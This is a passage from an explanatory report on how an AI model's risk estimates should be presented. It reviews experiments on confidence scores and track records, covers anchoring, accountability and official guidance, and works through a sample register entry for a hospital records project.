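| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI prediction | 79.0% |
| AI prediction and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| AI prediction and its confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| AI prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people with no AI. The other two groups with AI help would have done about as well by copying every prediction. The overall accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it doesn't help anyone decide which predictions to overrule.

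Case-by-case figures can also mislead people. Behzad and colleagues chose the program's mistakes so that half came with low confidence and half with misleadingly high confidence. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw either kind of case-by-case figure were less likely to accept the low-confidence mistakes but more likely to accept the high-confidence ones.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by several of the same researchers, recommends that medical AI systems show doctors how well the systems did on similar past cases, and describes this information as especially valuable when the AI is confident but wrong. The experiment gives little support for that claim. People who saw the results on similar cases accepted confident mistakes slightly less often than people who saw confidence scores, but the difference wasn't significant, and both groups accepted more of them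 than people who saw neither. A better argument for showing results on similar cases is that an organisation can calculate them from its own records, without relying on the assistant's stated confidence.

None of these experiments tested professionals making decisions in their own field. Two recruited members of the public, and Villavicencio and colleagues excluded anyone with a medical job. The military officers and officials in Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment were professionals, but the estimates they read didn't come from an AI. A finance director may well make better use of stated uncertainty than a member of the public facing an unfamiliar exam question, but these studies can't show whether that is true.

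### Reasons not to give a number

People tend to stay close to the first number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A project manager who would have put the chance of finishing late at 50% might read the assistant's 30% and write 35%. The board would then see two estimates that seem to confirm each other, although the manager's is mostly based on the assistant's.

This is a better reason to change the order of work than to leave out the number. An assistant's "unlikely" would probably lower the manager's estimate too, and nobody could see by how much. If the manager writes down an estimate before opening the assistant's, the board gets two separate views and can calculate whether the difference matters. A gap between 30% and 50% is worth an hour's discussion because, if the ranges are sound, a 30% chance of lateness gives a 3% chance of a large loss, which is within the limit, while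 a 50% chance gives exactly 5%.

A second objection is that some uncertainty cannot sensibly be expressed as a percentage. In *Beyond Quantification*, Flynn (2025) summarises a paper in which Delacroix and colleagues distinguish missing knowledge from situations that allow several legitimate interpretations. For example, a doctor who suspects domestic abuse may wonder whether asking about it would put the patient at risk. An AI that reports high confidence about the symptoms could distract the doctor from this harder question. Delacroix and colleagues would prefer the AI to suggest open-ended questions, and they want professions to decide together what kinds of uncertainty such systems should express and how.

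In the hospital project, no percentage can settle whether it is acceptable for nurses to work with two record systems for a month. The assistant should put that question to the clinical staff, but it can still estimate the chance that the overlap will last longer than a month. The board also makes a quantitative judgement even if the assistant leaves out the number. If the board turns down the testing team to save money, it is acting as if the team would cut the chance of lateness by less than 13 points.

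The objection about accountability is harder to answer. If the project goes badly, a manager can say that the 30% came from the assistant. The assistant can't be held accountable for the result, and its developer has never seen the project. A precise figure makes the excuse more convincing because it looks like the result of a calculation rather than someone's judgement. But an unsigned "medium" also leaves nobody accountable. The practical answer is for a named person to accept the estimate and have the authority to change it. If that person changes 30% to 40%, the register should keep both figures so that the organisation can later check whose estimates were more accurate.

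### What official guidance asks for

*Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, a guide for British government analysts, advises them to give a number where possible and support it with a probability word. They can use words alone if the audience already understands an established scale, although the studies of intelligence analysts suggest that few audiences do. The guide also advises them to state the period a probability covers, round the figures, and give both sides of a risk, such as an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure. They should put the two or three most important caveats first and explain what each means for the decision.

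The guide also warns against using 95% ranges by habit. Analysts should ask how much risk the decision owner wants to plan for. The hospital board's limit is 5%, so the most useful figure is the loss the project has a 5% chance of exceeding. That is £2.3m if the assistant's ranges are sound and about £3.5m if they contain only 60% of costs. The board can compare either figure with its £3m.

The guide takes a middle position on whether to give a number at all. If the analysis covers most of the uncertainty, the range should come first. If the biggest uncertainty lies outside the analysis, that should be the main message, and it may be better to give no figures. For example, if the hospital's supplier might be taken over and nobody has considered the consequences, an 80% range would mislead the board. The break-even point would still be useful, because it shows how much the testing team would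 have to achieve and doesn't depend on a forecast of how much it will.

Banks have had official guidance on using models in decisions for longer than most organisations. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced a 2011 version. The good practices it describes include comparing a model's outputs with what happened, telling users about its limitations, and making specific people responsible for each stage of its use. Banks also have independent experts challenge the model, and give them enough standing to get changes made.

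The guidance excludes generative AI, including language models, although its advice would suit an assistant that writes risk estimates. It also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. It therefore probably doesn't cover multiplying a likelihood score by an impact score, or the assistant that fills in those scores. The guidance isn't enforceable, and the Federal Reserve adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover.

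The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the other two regulators, supervises national banks. It announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI. In November it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title comes from the US administration's new term for AI. The OCC's bank examiners can use this framework to look at what a system may do, what would happen if it failed, who monitors it and who is accountable for its use.

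Under this framework, a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. The OCC gives the example of a simple program that can start payments, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. An assistant that drafts register entries should therefore have stricter controls than its drafting role suggests if a board decides whether to spend £200,000 based on its 30% estimate.

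The framework doesn't set supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). So neither American document obliges a bank to give a range, a confidence level or a track record with an assistant's estimate. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and according to a note, "a human" reviewed, edited and approved the text. A risk register should name the person who does this for an assistant's estimate.

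### A full register entry

The entry below applies these points to the hospital project, using invented names, dates and figures. In this example, the group has checked the assistant's past estimates and found its cost ranges too narrow, as in the 60% example.

| Field | Entry | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Event and period | Records system goes live after 30 June 2027 because the supplier delivers late or migration tests fail | Official guidance: state the period |
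| Chance | 30% late, 70% on time (late is "unlikely") | Finding: readers understand numbers better than words alone. Guidance: give both sides |
| Extra cost if late | 80% range £0.2m to £5.1m, with a 10% chance of costing more than £5.1m; P50 £1.1m. Assistant's original range: £0.4m to £3.0m | Finding: stated ranges are often too narrow. Judgement: explain the P90 in words |
| Chance of losing over £3m | 6%; the board's limit is 5% | Arithmetic from the corrected range |
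| Basis | Supplier contract, project plan and two interviews; contract schedule B not found | Judgement |
| Analytic confidence | Low: new supplier, no migration tested yet | Finding: professionals respond to the reasons behind a rating. Judgement: keep the label |
| Track record | Of 50 risks the assistant put at 20% to 40%, 16 happened. Of 40 costs, 24 fell inside its 80% ranges, 8 above and 8 below | Finding: results on similar cases improved decisions, while overall accuracy did not |
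| What would change it | Trial migration on 15 March 2027: success (70% chance) lowers the 30% to 15%, failure raises it to 65% | Finding: this affects whether people want to wait |
| Owner | Helen Marsh, finance director, accepts the estimate and decides on the testing team. Marsh's own estimate, written first: 40% | Judgement, in line with the bank regulators' emphasis on accountability |

The track record supports the 30%, since 16 out of 50 is 32%, but not the assistant's original cost range. Only 24 of 40 costs fell within the assistant's 80% ranges. If those ranges were sound, a result that low would occur only about three times in a thousand, so the group has good reason to widen the range. It does this by treating the original £0.4m to £3.0m as a P20 to P80 range and stretching it along the lognormal curve, as Capen suggested for petroleum engineers' estimates. An organisation without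 such a record should write "none yet" and leave the assistant's range unchanged. The board then knows that the 3% chance of losing over £3m depends on an untested range.

The P50 is included partly because people who see only a range may treat every value in it as equally likely. They would then put the middle of the corrected range at about £2.7m, more than twice the P50.

Marsh's 40% and the assistant's 30% lead to the same two decisions. At 40%, the chance of losing over £3m is 8%, which is also above the limit. With the corrected costs, the testing team is worth hiring at either figure, and hiring it now would cut the chance of losing over £3m to about 2% on the assistant's estimate.

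The basis and owner fields have the least experimental support. None of the experiments tested a complete entry like this one, and its length could be a problem, because Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust longer explanations more without judging them any better. Most of the fields therefore belong in the detailed record behind the register. The British guide also warns that caveats tend to disappear as a document moves up an organisation, so the ones that affect the decision have to stay beside the number. The row that the board reads could be:

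"We are unlikely to go live after 30 June 2027 (30% chance). If we are late, the extra cost has an 80% range of £0.2m to £5.1m and a P50 of £1.1m. The chance of losing more than £3m is 6%, above our 5% limit. The supplier is new, and the trial migration on 15 March could halve or double the 30%. Helen Marsh owns this risk."
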